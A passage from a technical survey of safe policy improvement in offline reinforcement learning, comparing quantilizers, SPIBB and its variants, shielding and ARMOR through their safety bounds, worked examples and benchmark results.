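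No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the baseline, so the quantilizer's probabilities satisfy $Q(a)\le\pi_B(a)/q$. If the hidden cost $c(a)$ is never negative, it follows that

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_a \pi_B(a)\,c(a).$$

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times the baseline's. If the baseline's average cost is 0.001 and $q=0.01$, the bound is 0.1. The quantilizer reaches this bound if the top 1% of actions each have a cost of 0.1 and the rest have none. A planner that always takes the best-looking of 10,000 equally likely actions could face a cost of 10, because that one action might account for all of the baseline's average cost.

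The quantilizer also has the highest estimated value of any rule with this guarantee. If a rule chooses some action $a$ with probability above $\pi_B(a)/q$, and the entire hidden cost falls on that action, the rule's expected cost is more than $1/q$ times the baseline's. Any rule with the guarantee must therefore keep the probability of every action $a$ at or below $\pi_B(a)/q$. The quantilizer maximizes estimated value within these limits by giving each action in turn as much probability as allowed, starting with the highest-ranked.

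The bound depends on costs never being negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends it to actions with hidden benefits of up to $b$, which can offset hidden costs in the baseline's average. For an average cost of $k$, the bound becomes $k/q+b(1-q)/q$. With $k=0.001$, $q=0.01$ and hidden benefits of at most 0.01, the bound rises from 0.1 to 1.09. If hidden benefits have no limit, there is no guarantee.

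Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games in which the stated reward differed from the real aim. The quantilizers did better than systems that maximised the stated reward. But they clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations in one task and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

The quantilizer needs the opposite kind of baseline from ARBRM. If the baseline always takes the same action, the top 1% of its choices is that action, so the quantilizer takes it too. If the baseline gives every action some probability, the quantilizer can improve on it, while ARBRM reduces to nominal planning.

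### Why sequences are different

In a sequential problem, the mean outcome of complete recorded runs still estimates the baseline's return. But a new policy may reach states that the baseline seldom visits, and the overall return doesn't show how well the baseline performs from them. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that departing from the baseline can lead to states where it is hard to recover good performance, even by switching back. In a bandit problem, the company can always rebuild its budget by playing the default, but in a sequential problem the default may earn less after a departure.

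In multi-step problems, hidden factors can also distort estimates for the baseline's own actions. Suppose the company's state "drifting away" contains loyal customers, who buy with probability 0.7 under the baseline's action, and bargain hunters, who buy with probability 0.2. Under the baseline, 80% of the customers in this state are loyal, so the recorded purchase rate is 0.6. A new policy that offers more discounts earlier might bring in 80% bargain hunters instead, and the same action in the same recorded state would then have a purchase rate of only 0.3. ARBRM would still use 0.6, however many records it had. This error arises because the recorded state omits customer type, which violates the Markov assumption. In a one-step problem, the omission doesn't harm the baseline's estimate, because the policy doesn't influence which customers arrive.

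The quantilizer's bound weakens too. If a quantilizer picks from the top 1% at each of two steps, a particular pair of actions can become $100\times100=10{,}000$ times as likely as under the baseline, and the bound on a cost that depends on the pair rises from 0.1 to 10. MIRI mentions that Taylor's paper shows that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Choosing once among complete policies keeps the factor at 100, but a company that has always followed one policy has no distribution of policies to draw from.

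When the hidden cost depends only on the state, the relevant factor is the largest ratio, across states, of the new policy's occupancy to the baseline's. If the baseline spends 0.02% of its time in some state and the new policy spends 10% there, the factor is at least 500, so an average cost of 0.001 under the baseline can become 0.5 under the new policy.

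## Copying the baseline where data is thin

Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB) reverses ARBRM's rule of treating the estimated model as exact wherever the baseline acts. SPIBB copies the baseline's choice wherever the estimated model is poor, and optimises freely everywhere else. The two methods differ most in states with few records. There, ARBRM may abandon the baseline's action after a few unlucky outcomes, while SPIBB keeps it because the records are too few to justify a change.

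Laroche and colleagues start from a criterion close to robust baseline regret. They want the policy with the highest return under the estimated model, among all policies that fall short of the baseline by at most a small amount $\zeta$ under every plausible model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \rho(\pi,\hat P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(\pi,\xi)\ge\rho(\pi_B,\xi)-\zeta\ \text{ for all }\xi\in\Xi.$$

Solving this exactly is still intractable, so SPIBB searches a smaller set of policies whose improvement over the baseline is easy to assess. SPIBB may miss the best solution, but it runs about as fast as nominal planning.

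### One state with four actions

SPIBB counts the records of every state-action pair and marks the pairs with fewer than $N_\wedge$ records, a threshold the planner chooses. In each state, the new policy gives every marked action the same probability as the baseline does, and gives the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value. Because these values depend on what the policy does later, SPIBB recomputes them and repeats the step until nothing changes.

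An example from Laroche and colleagues has four actions, two of which have too few records.

| Action | Estimated value | Enough records? | Baseline | SPIBB | Lower-SPIBB | Nominal planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Average estimated value | | | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

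SPIBB keeps the baseline's probabilities for $a_1$ and $a_4$ and moves the remaining 0.7 to $a_3$. Nominal planning puts all the probability on $a_4$, whose high estimate may be due to luck.

Lower-SPIBB (written $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB in the original paper) can lower the probability of a marked action but never raise it. It goes through the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest. A marked action gets at most its baseline probability, and the first unmarked action gets all the remaining probability. In the example, it drops $a_1$, which looks bad, and leaves $a_4$ at 0.2.

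Lower-SPIBB has no safety theorem, and the earlier example of 100 states with four records each shows why. ARBRM took an exit worth 0 in about 18 of those states, because the estimate for the baseline's action, truly worth 2, was too low by chance. SPIBB keeps the baseline's action in all 100 states, because four records are below any reasonable threshold. Lower-SPIBB would make the same mistake as ARBRM if the planner treated the exits as well known, because it may move probability away from a marked action whose estimate is too low.

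Unlike ARBRM, SPIBB does not turn into nominal planning when the baseline is randomised. With a deterministic baseline, SPIBB switches to an alternative only if both the alternative and the baseline's own action have enough records in that state. If both do, it compares their estimated values without allowing for error, whereas ARBRM still requires the alternative to be better in its worst case.

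### The safety theorem and the threshold it demands

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the SPIBB policy $\pi$ falls short of the baseline by at most

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|X||A|2^{|X|}}{\delta}}-\big(\rho(\pi,\hat P)-\rho(\pi_B,\hat P)\big),$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value a return can have. The second term is the gain that the estimated model predicts. The square root resembles the error function, but it contains the chosen threshold instead of the smallest count in the data. One neglected action therefore no longer ruins the guarantee for the whole problem.

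The proof divides each run into stretches. A stretch begins with a well-recorded action and continues for as long as the policy takes marked actions. SPIBB and the baseline choose marked actions with the same probabilities, so within a stretch the two policies differ only in how they choose the first action. The data contain at least $N_\wedge$ examples of each first action, so they give a good estimate of the average outcome of a stretch, even if the stretch passes through states with one or two records each.

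This argument requires that the baseline collected the data, because otherwise the recorded stretches would contain a different mix of marked actions. If a company copies its written rule but its records also include trials, it meets this condition only approximately.

The theorem asks for an enormous threshold. Ignoring the predicted gain and solving for $N_\wedge$ gives

$$N_\wedge=\frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2|X||A|2^{|X|}}{\delta}.$$

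The main test problem of Laroche and colleagues is a grid with 25 states and four actions, where no return exceeds 1 and $\gamma=0.95$. The baseline's return is 0.4 and the best possible is 0.6, so a tolerated shortfall of 0.1 is half the possible gain. For this shortfall and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is 25.6 and the factor in front of it is 1.28 million, so the threshold is about 33 million records. If 5% of the steps are trials, split evenly among three alternatives, each alternative reaches this count after about two billion visits to its state.

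The main comparisons in the experiments use thresholds between 5 and 20. At $N_\wedge=10$, the first term of the formula is 181, but two policies in this problem can differ by at most 1. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for the policies in the experiments, and the evidence for their safety is empirical.

A small threshold can also fail in practice. The company's records have six or seven observations of each alternative, so SPIBB returns the baseline unchanged at a threshold of 10. At a threshold of 5, every alternative passes and SPIBB becomes nominal planning, which switched to a worse action in about 45% of the states. With twelve observations of each alternative and a threshold of 10, SPIBB would still switch to a worse action in about 16% of the states.

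### How SPIBB did in the 2019 benchmarks

In the grid, an agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.75, in the opposite direction with probability 0.05 and to each side with probability 0.1. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets of each size and applied every method to each dataset. The sizes ranged from 10 to 10,000 runs through the grid. They report the mean return and the 1%-CVaR, which here is the average of the worst 1,000 results.

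Lower-SPIBB and RaMDP had the best mean returns, and SPIBB was close behind. In the worst 1% of results, Lower-SPIBB stayed above the baseline at every dataset size. SPIBB did slightly worse and fell below the baseline only with a low threshold and ten recorded runs. RaMDP had some disastrous results on small datasets. High Confidence Policy Improvement, Thomas and colleagues' method of testing a candidate policy on held-out data, was nearly safe, although its best setting used a confidence level of only 10%.

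Nominal planning beat the baseline on average, but its worst results stayed poor even with a lot of data because the baseline took some actions very rarely. The planner gave untried actions the lowest possible value, so the dangerous actions were those tried only once or twice. If the baseline takes an action on one visit in 1,000, the chance that the data contain one or two trials of it is about 10% after 100 visits, 55% after 1,000 and 0.3% after 10,000. The danger therefore rises with more data before it falls. Because some actions are rarer than others, a dataset of almost any size is likely to include some that have been tried only once or twice.

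A single record can mislead the planner. If an action that normally leads away from the goal slips towards it on its only trial, then in the estimated model that action always leads towards the goal. SPIBB ignores such an estimate until the action has enough records.

The robust MDP had the opposite problem and stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest and the estimated reward was almost exactly 0. Some states near the goal had few records. The uncertainty set in this benchmark allows errors in the rewards as well as in the transitions, so a poorly known action near the goal could have a clearly negative reward in the worst case. Staying in the middle therefore had the best worst-case outcome. With the safety test, the method returned the baseline for every dataset of fewer than 50,000 runs.

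**Uniformly random data.** Rerunning the grid experiment on uniformly random data breaks the theorem's assumption about where the data comes from. Both versions of SPIBB still clearly outperformed the other methods, but they were not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the data contained at most 20 runs. RaMDP no longer improved on nominal planning.

Lower-SPIBB also lost its lead and did slightly worse than SPIBB. A sensible baseline mostly takes good actions, so the actions it rarely takes tend to be bad, and dropping them is usually right. But in uniformly random data, an action's count is unrelated to its quality. Lower-SPIBB has another drawback if the planner will collect more data with the new policy, because the actions it drops produce no new records.

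A second benchmark used randomly generated problems with 50 states and four actions, each leading to one of four next states. Laroche and colleagues set the baseline's return at a chosen point between the returns of uniformly random actions and the best policy.

When the baseline was only 10% of the way up, almost any use of the data improved on it. Nominal planning and RaMDP had the best means and were safe, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. When the baseline was 90% of the way up, Lower-SPIBB had the best mean, followed by RaMDP, SPIBB and nominal planning. Judged by the worst 1% of results, only the two versions of SPIBB were safe, up to the small shortfall that the theorem allows. The strong baseline is the more relevant case for an organisation that has refined its rule over many years.

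### Replacing the threshold with a budget

With a threshold of 10, SPIBB treats an action with nine records like one with none, and an action with ten as fully known. Nadjahi and colleagues replace the threshold with a limit on the total change in each state. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, weights each change in proportion to the error, as described earlier, and keeps the weighted total within $\epsilon$. Giving marked actions an infinite weight and all others a small fixed weight turns it back into SPIBB.

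Suppose that in the four-action example the two poorly recorded actions have an error of 1 and the other two an error of 0.1. SPIBB's policy moves a probability of 0.4 from $a_2$ to $a_3$, so its error-weighted change from the baseline is $0.4\times0.1+0.4\times0.1=0.08$. The change is 0.19 for Lower-SPIBB's policy and 0.97 for nominal planning's. With a budget of 0.28 for this change, the best policy chooses $a_3$ with probability 0.7 and $a_4$ with probability 0.3, and its average estimated value is 3.3. It raises the probability of the promising but poorly known $a_4$ from 0.2 to 0.3, which neither version of SPIBB allows.

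Nadjahi and colleagues find this best policy by solving a linear program in each state. They also give a faster approximation, which repeatedly moves probability from the action with the lowest value to the action with the largest gain in value per unit of error, until it uses up the budget.

Soft-SPIBB was claimed to be provably safe, but *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* refutes an assumption of the proof with the $\sqrt n$ construction described earlier. That construction has only one action, so the only possible policy is the baseline, which cannot be unsafe. The refutation therefore invalidates the proof but does not show that Soft-SPIBB is unsafe.

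The repaired algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, adds a second condition. For each state-action pair, the planner averages the total discounted reward that followed in the records. By these averages, the new policy's choice in every state must be at least as good as the baseline's. The shortfall is then at most

$$\frac{\epsilon\,G_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute return of a single run.

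The theorem holds because the recorded averages measure the value of taking each action and then following the baseline. Replacing the averages with the true values changes the comparison in a state by at most $\epsilon G_{\max}$, and the discounted number of steps is $1/(1-\gamma)$. The term $2^{|X|}$ disappears from the logarithm because the errors concern one number per pair rather than a whole distribution over next states. The theorem requires the recorded returns for each pair to be independent, which returns from overlapping parts of the same run are not.

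### How much data the guarantees need

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* also calculates how much data these guarantees require on the river benchmark, which has 25 states and five actions. The baseline's return is 29.5 and the best possible is 43.1. The paper allows a shortfall of 8, more than half the possible gain. For SPIBB it reports a threshold of about 1.8 million records per state-action pair, although the formula gives about 2.1 million at the stated $\delta=0.05$. It leaves SPIBB out of the comparison because, at that threshold, the method would reproduce the baseline.

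For the repaired soft method, a shortfall of 8 corresponds to a budget of 0.01. At $\delta=0.01$, an action with 10,000 records has an error of 0.045, so the planner can move only 11% of the probability from one such action to another. Moving all of it would require about 810,000 records of each action.

The table gives the mean return over the worst 1% of 10,000 repetitions. The second version of the soft method uses an error function that shrinks when the recorded returns vary little. DUIPI estimates the variance of each action's value and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from that value.

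| Recorded steps | Repaired soft method | With variance-based errors | DUIPI | DUIPI's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The soft method guarantees a return of 21.5 in every row. No run fell below its bound, which suggests the bounds are too loose. DUIPI does best with a million steps, but its bound is approximate, because it ignores correlations between estimates and assumes the values are normally distributed.

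The ranking changed when the same paper tuned the methods for performance and ignored the guarantees. Methods that penalise uncertain actions, such as RaMDP, usually had the better mean, while methods that restrict the policy, such as SPIBB, did better in the worst 1% of results, particularly with little data. The best SPIBB method on both measures was a soft version that restricts only increases in an action's probability and, like Lower-SPIBB, has no safety theorem.

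### Tighter bounds

The term $2^{|X|}$ makes SPIBB's threshold grow in proportion to the number of states. It is there because an action might lead to any of them. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, remove it by breaking each transition into yes-or-no steps. Instead of asking which of $k$ states comes next, they ask whether it is the first, then, if not, whether it is the second, and so on. Each step has only two outcomes, so $2^2$ replaces $2^{|X|}$. The extra steps add at most about $|X|^2|A|$ artificial states, but this number appears only inside the logarithm:

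$$N_\wedge=\frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{8|X|^2|A|^2}{\delta}.$$

The artificial states exist only in the proof, so the planner runs SPIBB as before. The next table uses the values from the grid ($V_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.95$, $\delta=0.05$, $\zeta=0.1$ and four actions).

| States | Original threshold | Tighter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 million | 18 million |
| 100 | 101 million | 22 million |
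| 1,000 | 903 million | 28 million |

A second version replaces the general inequality for $\ell_1$ errors with an exact calculation for two outcomes and lowers the threshold further. Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that a problem with 100 states still needs over ten million records per pair, which is infeasible in practice.

In their experiments they chose an ordinary small threshold, computed the shortfall that the original theorem allows for it, and then found the smaller threshold that gives the same shortfall under the new theorems. With the smaller threshold, SPIBB began to improve on the baseline in the grid with about half as much data. At these sample sizes, however, the matched shortfall is far larger than any possible difference in return. For a threshold of 10 in the grid, the first new formula gives about 6, so the experiment amounts to running SPIBB with a threshold of 6.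 The new theorems do tighten the bound, but a planner who picks the threshold by trial and error could have tried 6 without them.

### Shared probabilities and pruning

SPIBB can pool the records of pairs that share the same unknown probabilities, as described earlier. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* applies the threshold to the pooled count, so the planner has to copy the baseline in fewer places. If 50 squares of a slippery floor have four records each and share one slipping probability, the pooled count is 200.

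The paper's planner also removes some actions before looking at any data. It needs to know the rewards and which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. For each state, the planner computes the return it could secure if every transition went as badly as possible. For each action, it computes the return if every transition went as well as possible. An action whose best case is below the state's worst case cannot be part of an optimal policy, so the planner deletes it.

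In 1,024 repetitions per setting, pooling reduced the data needed by more than two orders of magnitude in a grid and in a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Pruning reduced the data needed by about two orders of magnitude in a taxi problem and a version of Pac-Man, and had no effect in the other three environments. A more exact pruning method took six hours to show that it could not remove one pair from the 25-state grid.

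Pooling can make the worst runs worse, because a wrong shared estimate affects many states at once. In three of the problems, some policies performed worse than the baseline, and they fell further below it with pooling than without. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed this problem, and pooling still reduced the amount of data needed. A planner who pools records should therefore not reuse a threshold chosen for separate counts.

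### Shielding

SPIBB is only as safe as the baseline it copies. If the baseline sometimes takes a dangerous action in a rarely visited state, SPIBB will keep taking it there. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds a shield, which removes actions that are too likely to lead to a forbidden state.

The planner must know which states are forbidden, which are targets and which transitions are possible. It puts an interval around each estimated transition probability and computes, for every action, the worst-case chance of reaching a target without entering a forbidden state, assuming the safest choices afterwards. If that chance is at most $1-\theta$ for a chosen risk $\theta$, the shield removes the action from both the available choices and the baseline, and spreads the action's baseline probability evenly over the remaining actions. SPIBB then improves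 on this filtered baseline.

The paper compares SPIBB and DUIPI with and without a shield on four benchmarks, with 1,000 repetitions each. The shield helped most with small datasets and in the worst 1% of runs. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies almost never had a negative return, though with little data they avoided the holes without reaching the goal.

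Much of the shield's advantage on small datasets probably comes from the list of forbidden states and possible transitions, which ordinary SPIBB does not receive. In the benchmark with randomly generated problems, the interval around an estimate is about ±0.22 with 100 records and ±0.70 with ten. The interval at ten records rules out very little, so the shield relies mainly on the list. If no action in a state meets the risk limit, the implementation allows the one that comes closest, and the guarantee no longer applies in that state.

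The limit also applies to each action separately, not to the whole run. With $\theta=0.2$, a policy could take two actions in a row that each carry an immediate risk of 20%, for a total risk of 36%.

### A baseline known only from its recorded actions

SPIBB has to know the baseline's probabilities in order to copy them. When people made the decisions, there may be no written rule. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, use the recorded frequencies instead:

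$$\hat\pi_B(a\mid x)=\frac{N(x,a)}{\sum_{a'}N(x,a')},$$

with equal probabilities in states that never occur in the data.

This estimate describes the behaviour policy, including any trials. In the company's case, trials make up 2% of the steps and lower the chance of a sale on those steps from 0.6 to 0.4. Copying the recorded frequencies gives an overall chance of 0.596 instead of 0.6. If trials made up 20% of the steps, it would give 0.56, and a planner who knows the written rule should copy that rule instead of the frequencies.

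Simão and colleagues prove that the estimate adds at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|X||A|+4\log(1/\delta')}{2n}}$$

to the shortfall, where $n$ is the number of recorded runs and the overall failure probability rises by $2\delta'$. The number of runs matters, not the number of steps, because the states within a run depend on each other. A higher threshold for SPIBB can't reduce this term. If it could, a planner with no data at all could declare the baseline optimal and obtain a guarantee of matching it. With 50 states, four actions, $\gamma=0.95$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\delta'=0.05$, the term is still about 16 after 2,000 runs, in a benchmark where no return exceeds 1.

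The experiments were more encouraging. Over 250,000 repetitions on randomly generated problems with a strong baseline, SPIBB had a slightly better mean return with the estimated baseline than with the true one. Simão and colleagues attribute the similar result for Soft-SPIBB to chance errors in the estimated frequencies. The new policy benefits from errors that favour good actions, and the planner can often avoid states where errors favour bad ones. With few recorded runs, the worst results were poorer with the estimated baseline, but for SPIBB the difference had nearly disappeared at around 100 runs.

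A harder test was to steer a simulated helicopter. Its position and speed vary continuously, so states rarely repeat and simple counts are useless. The planner instead counts records of the same action in nearby states, giving closer ones more weight. Simão and colleagues estimated the baseline either from these weighted counts or with a neural network trained to predict the recorded actions. The table shows how often, across 1,000 datasets, the new policy beat the true baseline's average.

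| Method | Source of the baseline | 3,000 recorded steps | 10,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | True policy | 93% | 99% |
| SPIBB | Neural network | 58% | 97% |
| SPIBB | Weighted counts | 51% | 93% |
| Soft-SPIBB | True policy | 99% | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Neural network | 76% | 99.6% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Weighted counts | 79% | 98% |
| RaMDP | Not used | 0.6% | 88% |
| Double-DQN (no safeguard) | Not used | 0.1% | 8% |

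Not knowing the baseline reduced performance only a little with 10,000 steps of data, but a lot with 3,000. With so little data, SPIBB copies the baseline in many places, and the copy was poor. The true baseline scored 2.27 on average, but the neural network's imitation of it scored only 1.47. SPIBB raised this to 2.29, so most of its improvement only made up for the poor copy.

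## Methods for large problems: shared errors and single-step improvement

In large problems such as the simulated helicopter, states hardly ever repeat, so every state-action pair has one record or none, and the error function is 2 everywhere. The planner has to infer what happens in one state from records of similar states, usually with a neural network trained to predict the next state.

The uncertainty set has to change as well. In *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023) start from a class of candidate models and keep every model that fits the records about as well as the best one. They measure fit mainly by log-likelihood, which is the sum, over all records, of the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the observed next state.

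With $k$ candidate models, the planner can drop any whose log-likelihood is more than $\log(k/\delta)$ below the best and still keep the true model with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is because the ratio of a wrong candidate's likelihood to the true model's has an expected value of 1, so the chance that it exceeds $k/\delta$ is at most $\delta/k$, and these chances add up to at most $\delta$ over all candidates. For a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 16.8, regardless of the number of states. The limit doesn't grow with the data either, so a candidate whose log-likelihood falls behind the best by 0.01 per record is dropped after roughly 1,700 records.

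### Relative pessimism

Relative pessimism means seeking the largest worst-case gain over a baseline, which is also the aim behind robust baseline regret. ARMOR, the method of Bhardwaj and colleagues, optimises this objective over the set of remaining models without setting any error to zero. The set doesn't have to be rectangular, so in the earlier example of two energy dealers, every candidate model can have a single chance of a price rise that applies to both. The cheaper dealer is then better by 0.1 in every model, and the planner can switch without any trials, whereas ARBRM needed about 1,370.

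*ARMOR* (Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, distinguishes two kinds of policy improvement. Weak improvement compares the new policy only with the policy that collected the data, as SPIBB does, while strong improvement allows any baseline. The exact objective of Petrik and colleagues already allowed any baseline in problems with finitely many states, although Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues believed that earlier improvement guarantees were all weak.

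ARMOR's predecessor ATAC, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2022, gives only weak improvement. The reason lies in an identity for the gain. Let $Q_\pi(x,a)$ be the expected return, under a model $M$, from taking action $a$ in state $x$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Then

$$\rho(\pi,M)-\rho(\pi_B,M)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_x u_{\pi_B}(x)\,\big[Q_\pi(x,\pi(x))-Q_\pi(x,\pi_B(x))\big].$$

The sum runs over the states that the baseline visits. If the baseline collected the data, the recorded states are a sample of these states, and the planner needs no model of the transitions. ATAC therefore trains a policy against a value estimate that rates the policy as low, relative to the recorded actions, as the data allow. For any other baseline, the planner has to generate the states that the baseline would visit, which ARMOR does with models.

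### Two guarantees and the data they need

ARMOR's first guarantee is that its policy is at least as good as the baseline if the true model is in the set. The proof is the same as for robust baseline regret. The guarantee holds even if the records contain none of the baseline's actions or the planner keeps more models than necessary, since extra models can only lower the guaranteed gain. However, the class of candidates must contain the true model, and the planner must be able to represent the baseline exactly. If the class contains only an approximation of the true model, the policy can fall short of the baseline by an amount that depends on the approximation error.

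The second guarantee compares ARMOR's policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi'$. With $n$ records and returns between 0 and $V_{\max}$, the shortfall $\rho(\pi',P^\star)-\rho(\hat\pi,P^\star)$ is at most of the order of

$$\Big(\sqrt{C(\pi')}+\sqrt{C(\pi_B)}\Big)\,\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The coefficient $C(\pi)$ measures data coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all candidate models, of a model's mean squared error along the path of $\pi$ to its mean squared error over the data. It can't exceed the largest ratio of how often $\pi$ uses a state-action pair to how often the data contain it. As in Theorem 5 of Petrik and colleagues, errors at state-action pairs that neither policy visits don't count.

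For a baseline that collected nearly all the data, $C(\pi_B)$ is close to 1. Suppose 5% of the records come from trials, split evenly among three alternative actions, and a new policy always takes one of these actions in some state. That state-action pair has a sixtieth of the state's records, so the coefficient can be as high as 60. The planner may need about 60 times as many records to evaluate this policy as accurately as the baseline.

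Shared structure can greatly lower the coefficient $C$. For example, if the data contain no purchases from the cheaper energy dealer, the ratio of frequencies is infinite. But an error in the chance of a price rise is equally large at both dealers, so $C$ is 1.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain why coverage is a milder requirement than the one for off-policy evaluation by reweighting. Their example has one state, two actions and a behaviour policy that chooses at random. When reweighting is used to evaluate the policy "always take the first action" over 20 steps, it multiplies 20 factors of 2, so a record's weight can reach about a million. The coverage ratio is only 2, because the process keeps returning to the same state and every record of the first action is useful.

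Pessimism reduces the number of policies the data must cover. A planner that picks the policy with the best estimated value needs good data on every candidate. In a problem where two actions at each of 20 steps lead to separate branches, there are over a million paths, and no dataset can cover them all well. If the planner instead picks the policy with the highest lower limit on its value, it needs good data only on the policy it is meant to match. If $R(a)$ is the true value of policy $a$ and $R^-(a)$ is its lower limit, the chosen policy falls short of any policy $a'$ by at most $R(a')-R^-(a')$.

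### A baseline outside the data

Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the first guarantee with a row of five cells, where the process starts in the middle. The leftmost cell has a reward of 0.1 and the rightmost a reward of 1. The behaviour policy always went left, so the data include nothing to the right of the start. The baseline always goes right, which is optimal, but the planner isn't given this information.

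Most methods for recorded data would go left, because the records cover only that action. ARMOR considers a model in which going right earns 1. Under this model, going left earns 0.9 less than the baseline (ignoring discounting), while going right earns the same as the baseline under every model. ARMOR therefore copies the baseline. ARBRM would have no basis for a decision, because there are no records from which to estimate the baseline's transitions.

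The same reasoning applies if the rightmost cell is worthless. As long as a reward of 1 is plausible there, ARMOR goes right and gives up a guaranteed reward of 0.1. It still does no worse than the baseline, as promised, but the baseline performs poorly.

ARMOR can't improve on a baseline that is optimal under even one model in the set, because no policy has a positive gain under that model. It therefore can't improve on the policy from nominal planning if the estimated model is in the set. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that ARMOR also can't guarantee a gain over the solution of a robust MDP, or over the policy with the smallest worst-case regret against the best policy for each model. They prove the same for ARMOR's own output, so running it repeatedly brings no further guaranteed gain.

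These criteria lead to different choices. Jiang and Xie give an example with two actions whose plausible values have the same midpoint but different ranges, such as 0.4 to 0.6 for the first and 0.3 to 0.7 for the second. The first action has the better worst-case return. Both actions have a worst-case regret of 0.3 against the better action, and choosing between them by coin flip halves it to 0.15. A planner who maximises the worst-case gain over a baseline keeps whichever action the baseline takes. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the baseline is part of the goal's definition, not just a setting to tune.

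### What the gradient-based version gives up

The objective is hard to compute even for small rectangular problems, and nobody can solve it exactly with neural networks. The practical version of ARMOR trains a policy, one model and two value estimates together. In each round, the model and the value estimates take a gradient step that makes the policy look worse relative to the baseline. Penalties keep the model close to the data and the value estimates consistent with the model. The policy then takes a step in the opposite direction, with a learning rate a thousand times smaller. The algorithm also runs the learned policy and the baseline inside the model, starting from recorded states, to produce states that the data lack.

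The guarantee assumes that the planner finds the worst model. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the adversary is too weak, meaning that its gradient steps end far from the true minimum. The method also replaces the strict limit on how badly a model may fit with a penalty, whose weight needs tuning.

The ARMOR experiments used D4RL, a collection of recorded data from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The baseline was a policy trained to imitate the data. The table averages the published scores over nine walking and running datasets. RAMBO also trains a model against the policy, but it maximises the worst-case return without a baseline.

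| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| ATAC | 88.0 |
| ARMOR | 87.6 |
| ARMOR without the adversarial model | 84.7 |
| RAMBO | 83.7 |
| Imitation of the data | 31.9 |

In the version in the third row, the model only fits the data, so the guarantee no longer holds, yet the average drops by only 3 points, though results vary more between runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that the value estimates, which are still trained against the policy, supply enough caution. Whatever the reason, these benchmarks provide little evidence about whether the search for a worst-case model succeeds.

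A second experiment tested safety directly. The baseline imitated an expert, while the data came from other, mostly worse policies. ARMOR was clearly better than the baseline on five of the 14 datasets and no worse on the rest, where "no worse" meant that the confidence intervals overlapped. That is a lenient standard for results averaged over a few training runs. The policy in this experiment started as the baseline plus a small learned correction. When it started from an imitation of the baseline on the recorded states, it ended far below the baseline on some tasks. Some of the measured safety may therefore come from starting at the baseline and moving away from it slowly.

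ARMOR scored lower with a poor baseline. On one hopping-robot dataset, it reached 97 with the imitation baseline. With a hand-made baseline that switched at random between extreme actions and scored 1.3, it reached between 34 and 80, depending on the weight of the penalty.

### Improving on the baseline once

Single-step improvement avoids the game. The planner estimates $Q_B(x,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $x$ and following the baseline from then on. In each state, the new policy takes the action with the highest estimate. The planner stops after this one improvement, which is the first round of policy iteration starting from the baseline. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proposed a version for recorded data in 2021.

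Baseline data suits single-step improvement because most records show an action followed by the baseline policy, which is what the method needs. The planner can average the returns that followed each action, even if the runs pass through states that never recur. In large problems, it trains a network to predict these returns.

The gain has a second form, in which the new policy's occupancy appears together with the baseline's values:

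$$\rho(\pi,P^\star)-\rho(\pi_B,P^\star)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_x u_\pi(x)\,\big[Q_B(x,\pi(x))-Q_B(x,\pi_B(x))\big].$$

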